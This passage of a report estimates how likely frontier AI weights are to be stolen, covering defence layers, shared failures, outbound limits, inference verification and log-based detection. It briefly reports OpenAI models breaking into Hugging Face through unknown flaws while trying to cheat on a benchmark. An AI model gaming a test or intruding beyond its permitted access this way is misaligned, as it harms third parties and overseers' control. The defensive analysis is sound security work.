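To check that a reviewer was really examining the numbers, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and deliberate errors. It is also weaker evidence that he could estimate the right probabilities than that he could spot wrong ones.

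Because experts are scarce, the team also had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. In the cyber study, the simulated experts' probabilities closely followed the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, and they were less uncertain, especially about highly capable AI. The same gaps in the model's knowledge affect all five sets of estimates, so their agreement isn't a reason to narrow the range.

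### From ranges to a result

Once every input has a range, a Monte Carlo simulation can combine the ranges. It picks a random value for each input, favoring more plausible values, then calculates the result and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

In the worked example, suppose the foothold figure stays at 0.5, while each of the other four inputs has a 90% chance of lying between half and double its stated value. The yearly risk is 0.15% if all four are at the bottom of their ranges and about 33% if all four are at the top. But the four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor, 90% of the results fall between roughly 0.6% and 9%.

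The median result is still 2.4%, but the average is about 3.3% because the high results lie further from the median than the low ones. The average is the better single figure for a decision, since it is the overall chance of theft after accounting for uncertainty. The later calculations use 2.4% because it is easier to follow through the steps.

The errors may not be independent. An expert who overestimates attackers at one step will probably do so at the others, which widens the range again. Murray and colleagues handle this by taking all the values in each run from the same expert, so that a pessimistic expert's estimates stay together.

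They are open about what the method leaves out. Several of their cautions matter even more for weight theft than for ordinary cybercrime:

- They do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although an easier target should attract more attackers.
- They give unlisted routes a probability of zero, for simplicity.
- Their ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so they probably understate rare, extreme outcomes.
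- They chose scenarios that lean towards attacks that have happened before. No theft of closed frontier weights by break-in is on record to lean on.

Murray and colleagues go further and advise against using the exact numbers from their nine-expert study for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers for others to criticise. The same caution applies to the 2.4%, which was calculated from invented inputs.

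### Published forecasts of weight theft

There are some forecasts of weight theft to compare with a step-by-step estimate, although few forecasters have answered the same question.

Dean's *Security Forecast* is the most detailed. It adapts RAND's levels so that a developer reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights in an attempt lasting under two months. This is more precise than RAND's "likely", but a developer that only just meets the standard would still have about a 26% chance of losing its weights within a year if attackers of that class tried once every two months. The definition also excludes longer attacks, although RAND's top two classes of attacker can spend a year or more on an operation.

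In April 2025, Dean expected the leading US developer to be at RAND's level 3 by December 2026. The security assessments described in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* put both companies at or just below that level, so the forecast was about right or slightly too optimistic, though the assessors may not have applied his 95% test. Dean's scenario then has China stealing the leading US model in early 2027. That date has not arrived, and Dean gives the theft no probability. He could consider it plausible without thinking it more likely than not.

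Dean also reports a poll from a November 2024 workshop on AI security. Of 27 respondents, 21 agreed that a state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030, two disagreed and the rest were neutral. Each of the 21 might have put the chance anywhere above half, so the 78% who agreed can't be read as the chance of theft. People who attend such a workshop are also more likely than most to think the threat is serious.

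On Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, posted in late 2024, the median forecast from only six people was a 65% chance that the weights of some frontier developer's system would be stolen or leaked before 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over five years, that would be about 19% a year for the whole industry, or about 4% a year for each of five equally exposed developers. That is not far from 2.4%, but the question also includes leaks and any AI system the developer has made, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

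Traders on Manifold, where people bet play money, were more pessimistic. In May 2026, a market there gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2027 that hackers had stolen a model's weights. Two accounts marked as bots gave estimates of 18% and about 25%. One argued that a theft would have to happen, involve the weights and then be made public by a company with strong reasons to keep it secret. A single bet of 78 units of play money had moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%, so the price was weak evidence. With less than a month left, none of the four companies appears to have announced such a theft.

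Other markets are even thinner. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* stood at 50% with only three traders, so its price is very weak evidence. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a prediction that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model, which will be graded in 2027.

One forecast that has already resolved is Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), in which 57 people estimated the chance that Meta's OPT-175B would become public through a leak or hack before 2023. The median was 1%, and it didn't happen, but LLaMA leaked only two months after the question closed. The forecasters were right about one model over eight months, which is little evidence of how well they understood the risk of leaks in general.

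Forecasts of attackers' abilities have fared worse. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop "elite exploits", which break into widely used software without any action by its users. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. An estimate of weight theft that relies on forecasts from before 2026 probably understates attackers' abilities.

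### When AI runs the attack

AI can change both the number of attempts and the chance of completing each step, and it need not change them equally.

AI's clearest effect is to increase the number of attempts, because it reduces the skilled labour each operation needs. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. In a later spying campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The true increase is probably smaller, because targets, money and the patience of senior officers are also limited.

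Evaluations and incidents in 2026 suggest that the early steps have become easier too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Moving through a corporate network is a large part of getting from a foothold to the weights. But a simulated company may not have staff who notice an intruder and respond, so the result can't simply replace the 0.2 in the table.

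In July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence that AI can find new ways into well-run networks without human direction. It is weaker evidence of what outside criminals could do, because the attack began inside OpenAI and used an unreleased model.

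AI probably helps less with the last step. OpenAI found that its models had also used public code-paste sites, screenshot tools and services that capture web requests. These can carry a stolen password but not 2 terabytes of weights. On Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that somebody would confirm before 2027 that the models had taken any of OpenAI's weights. They would give a higher chance that the models took weights at all, because a theft might not be confirmed by then.

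Suppose that, in the worked example, AI raises the number of attempts from 4 to 12, the chance of a foothold from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of reaching the weights from 0.2 to 0.3. If the last two steps stay the same, the yearly risk rises from 2.4% to about 14%.

This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the new attackers are as skilled as the original ones. Suppose instead that the original four attempts improve in this way, but the eight new ones come from less skilled people whose chances of success at the four steps are 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The risk is then about 5.4%, of which the new attackers contribute only about half a percentage point. In this example, better tools for attackers who were already dangerous add much more risk than the new attackers do.

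Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of 2025 already increased the risk in seven of the cyber study's nine scenarios, but it did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. It is therefore less certain whether AI raises or lowers the risk for a developer that tests its own systems with its best model than for one that doesn't.

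### Can an adaptive attacker have a probability?

The main objection to all this is that attackers, unlike faulty parts, act deliberately. US aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards such a figure because parts don't change how they fail in response to safety measures. An attacker looks for the weakest route, changes plans when a defence improves, and may wait for years. A step's chance of success this year may therefore be a poor guide to its chance next year, when both the attacker and the defence will have changed.

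The objection is right that the calculation can easily mislead. Suppose the developer improves its network controls and halves the chance of getting the weights out, from 0.2 to 0.1. If attackers don't change their methods, the yearly risk falls from 2.4% to 1.2%. If they instead bribe someone to carry a drive out, with a 0.15 chance of success, it falls only to 1.8%. An estimate that assumes attackers won't adapt will overstate the value of almost every defence.

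There is also little agreement to rely on. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) attribute the field's lack of stable scientific consensus to the speed of technological change.

Defenders of explicit numbers reply that people have to decide how much to spend on security, and that these decisions imply an estimate of the risk even if nobody writes it down. Halstead and Righetti argue that even deeply uncertain estimates are better than intuition alone. Two security chiefs might both call the risk "low" and think that they agree. If one then puts the chance of reaching the weights at 0.02 and the other at 0.2, they can see that they disagree and which step to investigate. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can turn out to be wrong, which helps people improve the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is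 hard to refute.

This reply is stronger for ransomware than for weight theft. Ransomware attacks are common and their victims know about them, so people could check whether a predicted tenfold rise in damage had happened. For weight theft, a developer could wait decades to learn whether 2.4% was a good estimate, and might never notice a theft that counted against it.

The developer therefore has to correct its estimate using evidence about the individual steps. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are linked sets of probabilities that an estimator updates as evidence arrives. Suppose, for a single step, that the developer treats its 0.5 probability of an attempt gaining a foothold as if it rested on four earlier attempts, two of which succeeded. Over the next year, it investigates six serious attempts and finds that one gained a foothold. The new estimate is three successes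 in ten attempts, or 0.3, and with *N* still at 4, the yearly risk falls to about 1.4%. If two other intruders gained a foothold undetected, the true count is five in twelve, and the risk should have fallen only to about 2%.

On balance, the developer can still use 2.4% as a stated judgement about particular attackers, a particular set of defences and one year, but the objection shows that it shouldn't treat the figure as a fixed property of itself, like the failure rate of a pump. The developer should redo the estimate whenever any of these conditions changes, and should consider how attackers would respond to a new defence before lowering the estimate because of it.

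## Checking whether the layers of defence fail together

Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that one can fail without the weights being stolen. The 2.4% estimate for the invented developer counts the full benefit of these layers, because it multiplies a 0.3 chance of reading the weights by a 0.2 chance of getting them out. An attacker who has reached the systems that hold the weights therefore has a 6% chance of defeating both remaining layers. The 6% is correct only if 0.2 is the chance for attackers who have already read the weights. Someone who estimates each layer separately will probably miss whatever the two have in common.

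The controls on access to the weights and on outgoing traffic may depend on many of the same things. One administrator account might be able to unlock the weights and change the traffic rules. Both layers might run software from the same supplier, draw power from the same feed, or rely on the same few night-shift employees. An attacker who takes control of something both layers need doesn't have to defeat each layer separately.

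### What one administrator account does to the estimate

Suppose that an attacker who has reached the weight-holding systems has a 5% chance of capturing an administrator account that defeats both remaining layers. In the other 95% of cases, the layers fail independently, as before. The chance that both fail is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.107

The probability that they fail together rises from 6% to 10.7%. One attempt in ten reaches these layers, so each attempt now has a 1.07% chance of success. With four attempts a year, the yearly risk rises from 2.4% to 4.2%. All these figures are illustrative, including the 5%.

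A shared weakness matters more as the layers get better. If each layer stopped 99% of attackers, multiplying their failure rates would give a 0.01% chance of both failing. With the shared account, the chance would be about 5%, or 500 times higher.

The shared account also changes what the developer should fix. Halving each layer's chance of failure, to 0.15 and 0.1, would lower the yearly risk from 4.2% to about 2.5%. Ensuring that no single account controls both layers would lower it to 2.4% and would probably cost much less.

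### Common-cause failure in nuclear plants and on oil platforms

Safety engineers call an event or weakness that defeats several layers at once a common-cause failure. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a paper on control systems in nuclear plants, such a failure requires a cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components. In the example, the cause is the capture of the account, and the coupling factor is the account's power over both layers. Training staff to recognise deceptive emails makes capture less likely. Dividing the account's powers limits the damage however an attacker captures the account, including by methods nobody has thought of.

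The usual measure of common-cause failures is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from events which disable the whole group. If each component fails at a rate λ, the rate of common-cause failures is βλ and the rate of independent ones is (1 − β)λ. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the method to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems.

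For example, suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 0.01% of the time. With a beta factor of 10%, both fail about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often. Almost all of these double failures come from the common cause, so adding a third identical pump would help very little.

Typical beta factors are 1–10% for well-designed equipment, and higher when the components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Field data suggest that engineers have tended to set them too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed beta factors of 11–20% for the main types of safety equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5–7%. Among fire dampers,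 23 of the 44 dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed were part of common-cause events. The installations varied widely, and some had no such events for certain types of equipment. But the industry had based its earlier figures mostly on expert judgement and nuclear data, so the study is a reason not to rely on judgement alone for this number.

In the worked example, the shared account causes about 15% of failures in the layer that stops attackers reading the weights, and about 21% in the layer that stops them getting the weights out. These shares are close to what Hauge and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that 5% is right. Industrial beta factors mostly describe groups of similar parts, whereas encryption and a cap on outgoing data work quite differently from each other, which should make shared failures rarer. But attackers look for weaknesses that the layers share,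 which should make shared failures more common than among industrial parts such as valves.

A single average also hides differences between causes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory now estimate these figures. Their "alpha factors" give the chance that a failure event disables exactly one component, exactly two, and so on:

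α*ₖ* = *n*ₖ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of recorded events that disabled *k* of the *m* components in a group. The researchers also separated the events by cause. For environmental causes, such as fire or debris, their starting estimates of the chance of multiple failures were two to three times the general figure, and for faults inside a component they were about half of it. A developer should likewise estimate this chance separately for a captured account, a faulty software update and a loss of power.

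Even the nuclear industry is running short of data on common-cause events. The US database recorded 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 but only 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. This decline is presumably good for safety, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make estimates increasingly difficult. Weight theft has no comparable database, so estimates for it will have to come from judgement and tests.

When one digital controller operates many components, its failure can disable all of them. Ma and colleagues want analysts to include this link explicitly in the model of the plant rather than cover it with a general allowance for common causes. The shared administrator account is a similar link, so it should have its own branch in the attack tree. The general allowance can then be smaller, because it only has to cover dependencies that nobody has found.

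Finding one fault should raise that allowance. When a deficiency at a nuclear plant could have affected all the redundant components in a system, the NRC adjusts the probability that they fail together, and it has found that such joint failures are often a large part of the risk. If the invented developer discovers that one server gives too many people access to the weights, it should suspect the same fault in every other server that the same team set up.

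### Finding what the layers share

Norwegian petroleum rules require "sufficient independence" between safety barriers, which Hauge and colleagues explain as having measures in place to prevent several from failing at once. A developer can check for this by going through its layers two at a time:

1. List everything that each layer needs in order to work, including accounts, people, suppliers, software, power, rooms and written procedures.
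2. For each pair of layers, ask what single loss would defeat both.
3. Trace the dependencies further back. Two products with different names may contain the same chip or the same software library.
4. Estimate the chance that an attacker who has got this far could capture or break the shared item, and add it to the attack tree as a separate branch.
5. Remove the dependency where possible, then check again. Two new accounts are little better than one if the developer keeps both passwords in the same vault.

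Four layers make six pairs, and ten make 45. Groups of three don't need a separate search, because a loss that defeats three layers will turn up in each of their pairs. The calculation should still count that loss only once.

For the invented developer, the check might produce this table:

| Pair of layers | A single loss that defeats both | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and encryption | An administrator account that can grant access and release keys | Give the two powers to different people |
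| Access control and outbound limit | The administrator account in the worked example | Fix the limit in hardware that the account can't change |
| Access control and monitoring | The login service that both of them trust | Give the monitoring system its own logins |
| Encryption and outbound limit | A flaw in a network device that does both jobs | Use separate devices from different suppliers |
| Encryption and monitoring | A bribed member of the small team that runs both | Divide the team and require two approvals |
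| Outbound limit and monitoring | A power feed that supplies both | Use separate feeds, and block traffic if either control stops |

The developer can find dependencies missing from its diagrams by reviewing its own incidents. Hauge and colleagues sorted failures into independent and shared ones by reading their descriptions and talking to the equipment's operators. They then wrote checklists covering design, environment, and operation and maintenance. Operation and maintenance is easy to overlook in a data centre, where the same contractor may repair two systems that are separate in every technical respect.

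### How the SL5 draft separates its layers

The SL5 draft gives several answers to the question in the second step, but Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much any of them lowers the risk.

For connections between buildings, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies. Data passes through both, so a flaw in one company's hardware, software or handling of keys shouldn't expose the data. This follows a "Rule of Two" used by the US National Security Agency. If, for example, each device had a 10% chance of failing against a particular attacker, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%.

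However, devices from different suppliers don't always fail independently. They may use the same published encryption method, and a mathematical break in that method would defeat both. More varied equipment also makes the system more complex, which can lead staff to set it up incorrectly. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any number of encryption devices can secure a long-distance connection against a state.

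The draft's weight enclaves separate the weights from the rest of the company's secure network, which itself has no connection to outside networks. An attacker who takes over the wider network therefore does not automatically control an enclave. Enclaves in different buildings have no direct network connection to each other, and they run only software that the developer has tested and signed. AI models can write and run experimental code only outside the enclaves. However, all the enclaves rely on the same signing process, and whoever controls it might be able to get malicious software into every one of them.

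The third answer is two-person authorisation. Operations on the weights or their keys need approval from two people, one of whom must hold the highest of five internal clearance levels. The draft recommends enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person has all of it. At least two authorised people must also be present at all times in the rooms that house the secure network.

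In the worked example, this rule would mean that an attacker has to capture two accounts instead of one. If the attacker had an independent 5% chance of capturing each account, the chance of capturing both would be 0.25%, and the yearly risk would fall from 4.2% to about 2.5%. But if both people use the same type of laptop and the same help desk, capturing the first account may make the second much easier to capture. If that raised the chance of capturing the second to 30%, the yearly risk would be about 2.9%, which is still lower than without the rule.

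Some dependencies are beyond a developer's control. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect their own memory even after an attacker has taken over the host server. They report that in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, both the memory protection and the software checks depend on a protected area of the server's main processor. Compromising that area could therefore defeat two layers that appear separate. Chip designs take years to change, so in their draft they tell developers to involve manufacturers early.

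### A limit that works without detection

Monitoring protects the weights only if somebody notices the theft and acts in time. An outbound bandwidth limit restricts how much data can leave whether or not anyone notices. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce this limit, as a last barrier if the other defences fail.

The protection comes from the size of the file. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, and dividing by the speed of the connection gives the shortest time in which an attacker could move all of it:

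| Outbound limit | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | About 5 years |

At 1 gigabit a second, the attacker could copy the weights within one night shift. At 1 megabit, the attacker would have to stay connected for half a year, and at 100 kilobits the model would probably lose most of its commercial value before the copy was complete.

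Whether the limit on outgoing data fails along with the other layers depends on how it is enforced. If it is a software setting, an attacker with the captured administrator account might be able to raise it from 1 megabit to 1 gigabit per second, and would then need hours instead of months to copy the weights out. If it is a physical property of the connection, the attacker can use the account to unlock the weights but not to send them out faster. In the worked example, a physical limit would remove the 5% shared failure and bring the yearly risk back to 2.4%. If it also cut the chance of getting the weights out from 0.2 to 0.05, with most of the remaining chance coming from routes that avoid the network, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.6%.

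### When the limit fails

A limit set for a large model does little to protect a small one. At 1 megabit a second, a thief could copy out a 20-gigabyte model in less than two days. Compression also weakens the limit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could shrink weights 16 to 100 times, cutting a transfer from months to days. Its direct tests used models far smaller than those at the frontier, but a cautious developer would still set its limit for the smallest copy worth stealing. If that copy were a sixteenth of the full size, the transfer would take about 12 days instead of 185.

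The limit should also apply to the combined traffic through all exits. The invented developer has two sites. If each could send 1 megabit a second, an attacker inside both could take half the file from each and finish in 93 days.

A network limit also doesn't stop anyone from stealing a disk, including the encrypted disks that carry larger transfers between enclaves. The two-person rule and the disks' encryption have to protect against this kind of theft.

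The hardest case is a model that serves the public, because a limit that slows thieves also slows customers. If the developer's service sends out 1 terabyte of answers a day, the limit can't be lower than about 93 megabits a second, and an attacker who could use all of that capacity would need only two days to take the weights. Thiergart and colleagues state that the limit depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave, and they require other controls where it isn't. Their enclaves are mainly for training and internal use, where output is easier to keep small. They suggest processing results inside the enclave and removing the model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out.

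Compressing the answers would allow a stricter limit on outgoing data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more concisely and then compressed the text, which reduced it to about 3% of its original size. If the developer could do this for all its traffic, 1 terabyte a day would become 30 gigabytes, and stealing the weights at that rate would take 67 days instead of two. However, customers would get shorter answers, and the method wouldn't achieve the same reduction for images or video.

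The researchers also tried a more extreme version, in which a small model answers the user and improves its answer by asking a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the large model's servers. This fixed 23–72% of the problems that the small model got wrong and a larger one could solve on the easier tests, but only 7–38% on harder tests. The method could help protect a very valuable model, but most customers would notice the loss of quality.

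### Checking that the answers are genuine

If a public service has to send out a lot of data, the developer can use inference verification to check whether that data is what the model should have produced. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of past requests and compares the results with the answers customers received. Small differences are normal because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. Larger differences may mean that someone is hiding stolen data in the answers or that the system has a bug.

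An attacker then has to choose between a fast transfer that the check will probably catch and one slow enough to pass as normal variation. In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, kept the data that could leave unnoticed below 0.5% of the traffic, with few false alarms. This would make covert theft more than 200 times slower, and they estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

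The same slowdown would turn the hypothetical developer's two days into more than a year. The bound is meant to hold even against attackers cleverer than the researchers, because it limits how much data any unflagged answer could carry. But it covers only data sent through the model's answers. It also assumes the attacker can't steal hardware, use other channels, tamper with the records of past requests or predict which answers the server will check. The researchers say the method can't protect weights by itself.

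The verification server also needs the pairwise check. An attacker who controls the servers that run the model may be able to take over the verification server by the same route, and Rinberg and colleagues call protecting it one of the main challenges. They suggest running it on separate equipment with almost no network connection, or using a version of the code from before the intrusion. Checking an answer takes much less computing than writing one, and the server needs to check only a sample, which makes these protections more practical. If the developer lets its usual administrator account manage both sets of servers, an attacker who captures that account can turn off the checks and take the weights in two days.

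## Estimating whether a partial intrusion will become a theft

The 2.4% and 4.2% estimates describe attackers who start outside. A developer often has to judge an attack that has already got part of the way in, when only the remaining steps protect the weights. With the shared administrator account included, the invented developer's illustrative chance of losing the weights to a single attacker is:

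| How far the attacker has got | What the attacker still has to do | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | Everything | 1.1% |
| Has a foothold | Reach the weight-holding systems, read the weights, get them out | 2.1% |
| Inside the weight-holding systems | Read the weights, get them out | 10.7% |
| Can read the weights unencrypted | Get them out | 32% |

Each figure is the product of the probabilities of the remaining steps. An attacker who has not started has a 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.107, or 1.1%, chance of stealing the weights. The 0.5 drops out once the attacker gains a foothold, and the 0.2 drops out once they reach the right systems.

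The 32% is higher than the developer's original 20% estimate of an attacker's chance of getting the weights out because some intruders have captured the shared account. About 15% of the intruders who can read the weights got that far by capturing the account, which also lets them switch off the outbound limit, so they are counted as certain to succeed. The other 85% still have a 20% chance. The overall chance is therefore 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 32%. This means that how far an intruder has got is evidence about what they have captured.

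How far an intruder has got is also evidence about who the intruder is. Suppose that of every 100 footholds, criminals gain 80 and states gain 20, and that 10% of the criminals and 60% of the states go on to reach the systems that hold the weights. Eight criminals and 12 states then reach those systems, which matches the overall figure of 0.2. The states' share of intruders has risen from one-fifth at the foothold stage to three-fifths near the weights. If investigators can tell which kind of attacker they face, they should replace the table's averages with figures for that kind.

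The table applies to an intruder whose further progress is unknown. Once the developer has found the intruder and closed every way back in, the chance that this intruder will steal the weights later is almost zero, but the intruder may already have copied them.

### The race between theft and detection

Dwell time is how long an intruder stays inside before being found or leaving. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found a median dwell time of 14 days in the break-ins it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). The median was 122 days for espionage, and also 122 days for North Korean workers who get hired remotely under false pretences. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, averaged 393 days.

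The 14-day figure is a poor guide to weight theft because it includes extortionists who announce themselves. Attackers were the first to tell the victim about the intrusion in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases. Someone stealing weights has no reason to tell the victim, so 122 days is a better starting point for a state or a planted employee.

Whether the intruder finishes first depends on the length of the job as well as on the dwell time. If the chance of being caught is the same every day, and *m* is the median dwell time, an intruder who needs *T* more days has a chance of (1/2)^(*T*/*m*) of finishing undetected. An average of 393 days corresponds to a median of about 272. Applied to the transfer times for the invented developer's 2-terabyte file, this gives:

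| Typical dwell time | 4.4 hours (full file, 1 gigabit a second) | 11.6 days (compressed to a sixteenth, 1 megabit a second) | 185 days (full file, 1 megabit a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 14 days | 99% | 56% | 0.01% |
| Median of 122 days | 99.9% | 94% | 35% |
| Average of 393 days | Over 99.9% | 97% | 62% |

A limit of 1 megabit a second would almost certainly stop the 14-day type of intruder from copying the full file, but that intruder would still have a better than even chance of copying a compressed version. At that limit, a typical spy would have about a one in three chance of copying the full file and would probably be able to copy the compressed version. A limit of 100 kilobits a second would reduce the spy's chance of copying the full file to less than one in 30,000.

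These percentages are rough and cover only the transfer. A connection that carries data at its maximum rate for half a year should look suspicious, so the real chance of detection probably rises as the transfer goes on. However, dwell times come only from intrusions that somebody eventually found, so they may understate how long intruders go undetected. The developer also shouldn't multiply these figures by its 0.2 estimate of the chance that an intruder gets the weights out, because that estimate already includes the chance of being caught. Comparing transfer time with detection time is one way to check whether 0.2 is reasonable.

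*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that victims' own staff or tools were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders gave the warning in 34% of cases. Outsiders often notice a theft because the stolen data turns up somewhere, but they would have nothing to notice if a state ran stolen weights on its own computers.

Kutscher also reports that the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Groups that specialise in break-ins now often install their partner's tools during the first intrusion. A clumsy intruder with a foothold in the sales department may therefore be working for a much more skilled one. The invented developer should not put the chance of theft from such a foothold below 2.1% just because the intruder seemed unskilled.

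Detection doesn't always stop an intruder either. Some of the malware that Mandiant found on network equipment survives reboots and standard clean-up. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an expelled intruder still has access, the remaining chance of theft is about 0.2%, which is small but enough to justify another search.

### Scoring near misses

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also uses partial failures, such as a pump that won't start, to learn about the risk of reactor core damage. Core damage is so rare that counting cases gives little information about how likely it is, but partial failures are more common. In accident precursor analysis, the NRC calculates the chance that a partial failure would have led to core damage. It calls an event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

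The calculation counts the failures that happened as certain, but it gives the parts that worked their ordinary chance of failing. Suppose that one of the two pumps in the earlier example fails and the other starts normally. Because a tenth of the pumps' failures have a common cause, the second pump had about an 11% chance of failing too, and the score uses that figure even though the pump started.

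The developer can use the state table to score incidents in the same way. If an intruder reaches the weight-holding systems but the encryption keeps the weights unreadable, the incident scores 10.7%, even though the intruder took nothing. The score is that high because the encryption and the outbound limit together fail against about one in ten intruders who get that far. An incident in which the intruder never gets beyond a stolen sales account scores 2.1%. The NRC's thresholds would not help here, because every foothold scores far above one in a thousand. The developer could instead record every foothold and require a full investigation of any that scores 10% or more.

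The scores are good for ranking incidents, but their sum overestimates the number of thefts. Consider 1,000 footholds at the invented developer. On average, 800 intruders get no further, 133 reach the weight-holding systems but can't read the weights, about 46 read the weights but don't get them out, and about 21 steal them. If the developer scores each failed intrusion at the furthest point it reached, the scores add up to about 46 expected thefts, more than twice the true number. The total is too high because the developer picks the most alarming moment of each intrusion after seeing how it went. To predict thefts, the developer should score all 1,000 intrusions at the same stage, such as the foothold, where a 2.1% chance of theft for each gives the correct total of 21.

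Scoring also requires a realistic model of what would have happened next. The NRC can base its models on decades of data on pumps and valves, but an AI company would have to rely mostly on judgement, so a score can only be as good as the estimates in the state table. The 10.7% in the worked example comes from invented figures.

### Did this intruder take the weights?

After an intrusion, the most urgent question is whether the weights have already been stolen. Suppose investigators know that someone reached the systems holding the weights but not what happened next. Before they look at the logs, the chance of theft is 10.7%. They then search the outgoing traffic logs, which would show 90% of bulk transfers, and find no bulk transfers.

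Of 1,000 intruders who got this far, 107 would take the weights and 893 would not. The logs would reveal about 96 of the 107 thefts and miss about 11, so they would be clean in about 904 cases, including the 11 missed thefts. If the logs are clean, the chance that this intruder took the weights therefore falls from 10.7% to 1.2%.

This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of an explanation after new evidence. Nearly everything depends on the 90%:

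| Share of bulk transfers that the logs would show | Chance of theft after a clean search |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| 50% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A company in any of these four positions could truthfully announce that it had found no evidence of weight theft. The company with no useful logs would have learned nothing from its search. The announcement is informative only if the company also gives the chance that its logs would have shown a theft, or enough detail for others to estimate it.

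Developers often lack old logs. Mandiant describes 90 days of retention as standard, which is far too short for intrusions that last a year. If an intruder stayed for 393 days and could have moved the weights on any of them, but the developer has logs only for the last 90, a search of the logs would find about 21% of thefts. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the weights were stolen is then 8.7%. An outage that stops logging has a similar effect.

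Intruders also delete logs, and those who can steal the weights are the most likely to be able to. In the worked example, almost half of successful thieves use the shared administrator account. If that account can also erase the traffic records, a search of the logs misses all of those thefts and a tenth of the rest. Finding nothing then lowers the chance of theft only to 5.9%, five times the figure for logs that the intruder can't alter. Copying the logs immediately to a separate system with its own accounts would restore most of their value, though they still wouldn't record someone walking out with a disk.

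Mandiant points out that when logs don't show whether an intruder took data, companies may have to assume and disclose the worst. That means warning customers whose records may be safe or, if the data is model weights, planning as if a rival state already had the model. A developer can avoid much of this by testing its logs in advance. The only good way to do that is to have a red team stage transfers and check which ones the logs record.

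### Is the developer more exposed than it thought?

An intrusion also provides evidence about how far the next one might get. The invented developer estimates that an intruder with a foothold has a 0.2 chance of reaching the systems that hold the weights and, if it does, a 0.107 chance of defeating the remaining layers of defense. To update these estimates, the developer has to decide how confident it is in them.

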